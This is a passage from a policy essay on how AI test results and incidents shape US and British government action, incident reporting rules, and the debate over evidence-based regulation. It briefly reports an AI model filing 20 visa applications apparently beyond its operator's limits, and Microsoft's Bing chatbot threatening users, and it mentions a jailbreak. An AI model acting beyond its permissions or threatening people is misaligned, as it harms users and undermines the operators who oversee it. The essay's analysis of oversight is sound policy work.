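Officials may have known more than they told Anthropic. But as far as the public can see, months of warnings and a published government test led to a voluntary scheme, while one jailbreak that officials described orally led to a worldwide shutdown. The difference came from existing legal power, not the strength of the evidence. The Commerce Department could already impose export controls without first negotiating a text with the industry.

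### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump named four officials to lead his AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The others are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The task force has no legal powers of its own, as Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, but its members have some. For example, the FTC can order companies to answer questions, and Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, reports that the task force is concentrating on using existing law.

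It also inherited a voluntary accord that AI chief executives had signed in late September and that Trump called "morally binding". Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets companies decide how much oversight they get.

On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department about the 20 visa applications that its model had filed. The next day, the task force responded with a statement demanding that companies disclose such incidents and remedy any harm. The timing and content of the statement are very clear evidence that Anthropic's disclosure influenced the task force.

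The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. That started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. The task force also made two decisions that matter for evidence.

The task force commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. According to Stan, the report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". If the advisers are the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, many of them have a stake in the findings, since the Revolving Door Project describes the council as full of technology executives and billionaires. They will know a lot about AI companies, but the report would be more credible if each section named its writers and their shareholdings.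 The task force also plans to hear from consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune.

The task force also asked Michael to build a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. A day after the meeting, NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Its ten steps include keeping evidence, shutting down the unwanted activity and notifying the government. The agencies probably began writing it well before Anthropic's disclosure, because three agencies rarely agree on a technical document in a week.

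Their definition of an incident is broader than California's. It covers significant actions that an AI agent takes without being told to and that bypass its operator's limits, even if nobody is hurt. The visa applications would probably count. But all ten steps are voluntary, while the task force calls reporting an obligation. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, notes that the task force's statement named no penalties. A company could reasonably conclude from the two documents that staying silent would have no consequences.

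Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, from a software company's news page, reports that the task force's latest step was to urge agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents. This could encourage reporting by making it less expensive than silence. Suppose a company would face $10 million in penalties if it reported an incident. If it kept quiet, it would face a 20% chance of discovery and a $30 million penalty, for an expected cost of $6 million. Reducing the penalty for companies that report to $3 million would make reporting the less expensive choice. The risk is that a company could be careless and then escape most of the consequences by reporting the incident.

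According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), companies were still deciding on 30 November how, when and what to report. The task force therefore still depended largely on what companies chose to tell it.

Officials were planning the reporting system and urging limits on liability before the science advisers' report appeared, so if the task force announces either in February, the report should not get credit for the idea. A new biosecurity rule that repeated one of the report's findings would be much better evidence of its influence.

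### From AISI to the British government

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its staff can brief ministers without publishing anything. Ministers have no legal duty to respond to its findings, and the public usually can't tell whether a particular test changed a minister's mind.

The clearest public case from 2026 did not reach ministers. In December, after two OpenAI models solved AISI's Zero Energy simulation, the National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience.

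AISI's result probably explains the timing and urgency of the advice, but it may not explain the content. The centre had been warning about AI-assisted attacks since January 2024 and could have given much the same advice in any month. Issuing it was also an easy decision, because advice costs the government almost nothing and needs no vote in Parliament.

Turning assessments into legislation is much harder. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell wrote in February 2025 that Britain had so far relied on non-statutory measures but might have a draft law within a few months. Britain still has no general AI law, although AISI has since published some of the most alarming test results from any government.

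### Should evidence come before regulation?

Casper and colleagues respond to politicians and researchers who want strong evidence of harm before governments regulate AI. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made this argument in 2024 when he vetoed an earlier safety bill, SB 1047. The investor Martin Casado wrote that governments should wait until they understand the marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond that of existing computer technology.

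Casper and colleagues argue that waiting for evidence before regulating AI can prevent that evidence from being produced. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for instance, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Technology companies also employ or fund many of the researchers who might find problems. Some harms are hard to measure, and there is no record of an unprecedented disaster before it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986.

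Casper and colleagues base their solution on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems (for example, by banning a product), and process rules, which limit how they do it (for example, by making them keep records). They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but think it is a reason to pass process rules sooner, because those rules produce the evidence. Similarly, an official can require food labels to list ingredients without first proving that any of them is harmful.

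They list 15 goals of this kind, including registering models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and letting outsiders assess risks. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine and partly adopted five, while Britain had adopted one by setting up AISI. California has since adopted several through SB 53.

Casper and colleagues also answer two objections. The first is that the rules are a burden, to which they reply that large developers have already promised to do the most demanding parts. The second is that reporting rules will lead to stricter ones. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded people, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information.

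A rule can demand evidence that nobody yet knows how to produce. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes this criticism of a proposal for governing frontier AI. The proposal's most important requirements, such as tests for severe risks and outside audits, rely on "methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist". There are no agreed measures of loss of control and no body of certified assessors. If a law requires a test anyway, companies will run a bad one, and officials may treat the score as proof of safety for years.

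*The Great American AI Act* (2026), a draft federal bill from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, treats protection against catastrophe as acceptable if it is enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and might cause $1 trillion in damage. It would pass at a 1% chance of disaster, where the expected damage is $10 billion, but fail at 10%, where it is $100 billion. Experts' estimates often differ by more than a factor of ten, so the result could depend on which expert the company hired.

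Reviews also take time and staff. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite the policy analyst Neil Chilson's observation that companies had recently released six models in three months. The average workload follows from a simple formula:

models under review at once = models arriving each month × months each review takes

At two models a month, about six would be under review at once if each review took 90 days, and about two if each took 30. CAISSI's budget is small, so there was a practical as well as a political argument for the June order's cut in review time. A company that takes part also launches later than a rival that doesn't. Frazier and Rozenshtein think reviews are worth the workload and delay, because a government with no settled process will improvise one in a crisis and probably overreach. They published that warning 17 days before the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to switch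 off two models.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Casper and colleagues mention in a footnote that one of the papers they criticise, by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, also calls for a registry and incident reporting, though without giving regulators a particular role. Reporting incidents, registering models and recording how much computing power went into them require no new science, and governments could require all three now at fairly low cost. The objection that methods are missing is much stronger against compulsory audits of loss-of-control risk, where it would make more sense to fund research and trials before setting a legal pass mark.

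### How politics bends the evidence

Even good evidence can reach a decision in distorted form, most simply through selective quotation. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. A lobbyist could quote only the part about a high standard to oppose an incident-reporting rule, even though their paper supports such rules.

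Casper and colleagues come close to inferring bad faith from calls for more evidence. They print lines from a 2024 letter about AI regulation beside similar ones from a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965 and a scientist arguing against climate action in 1990, and invite readers to guess which is which. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries did use calls for more research to delay regulation. But an honest sceptic would use much the same words, so the resemblance is weak evidence about anyone's motives. It is more informative to ask sceptics what evidence would change their minds and whether they support collecting it.

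Officials can also commission a report to put off a decision. From outside, this looks the same as a sincere request for advice, at least at first. A sincere request usually has a deadline, a specific decision that depends on the answer, and a way for the writers to get the data they need. The task force's 120-day limit suggests sincerity. It did not discuss new rules at its first meeting, which is less encouraging, though it may simply want the report first.

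Caveats disappear even when nobody intends to mislead. Aydogan's headline contains the word "mandates", but the story mentions the absence of penalties in its last line. Axios described the early access in the June order as lasting up to 30 days before models are "released", omitting that the period ends when trusted partners get the models. The attribution of a quotation can also change. Axios attributed the remark that the May draft was "just something doomers wanted" to an unnamed person, while Lennett's article, published 12 days later, attributes it to Sacks.

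These are small slips by careful reporters. Officials made the same kind of mistake about Curveball, a source whose claims helped make the case for a war. An assessor can make a caveat harder to lose by putting it in the same sentence as the finding, as in "the model captured a network that had no active defenders". A footnote is more likely to be dropped when someone copies the finding. The assessor can also ask to see the one-page briefing note before it goes to the minister, who may read nothing else.
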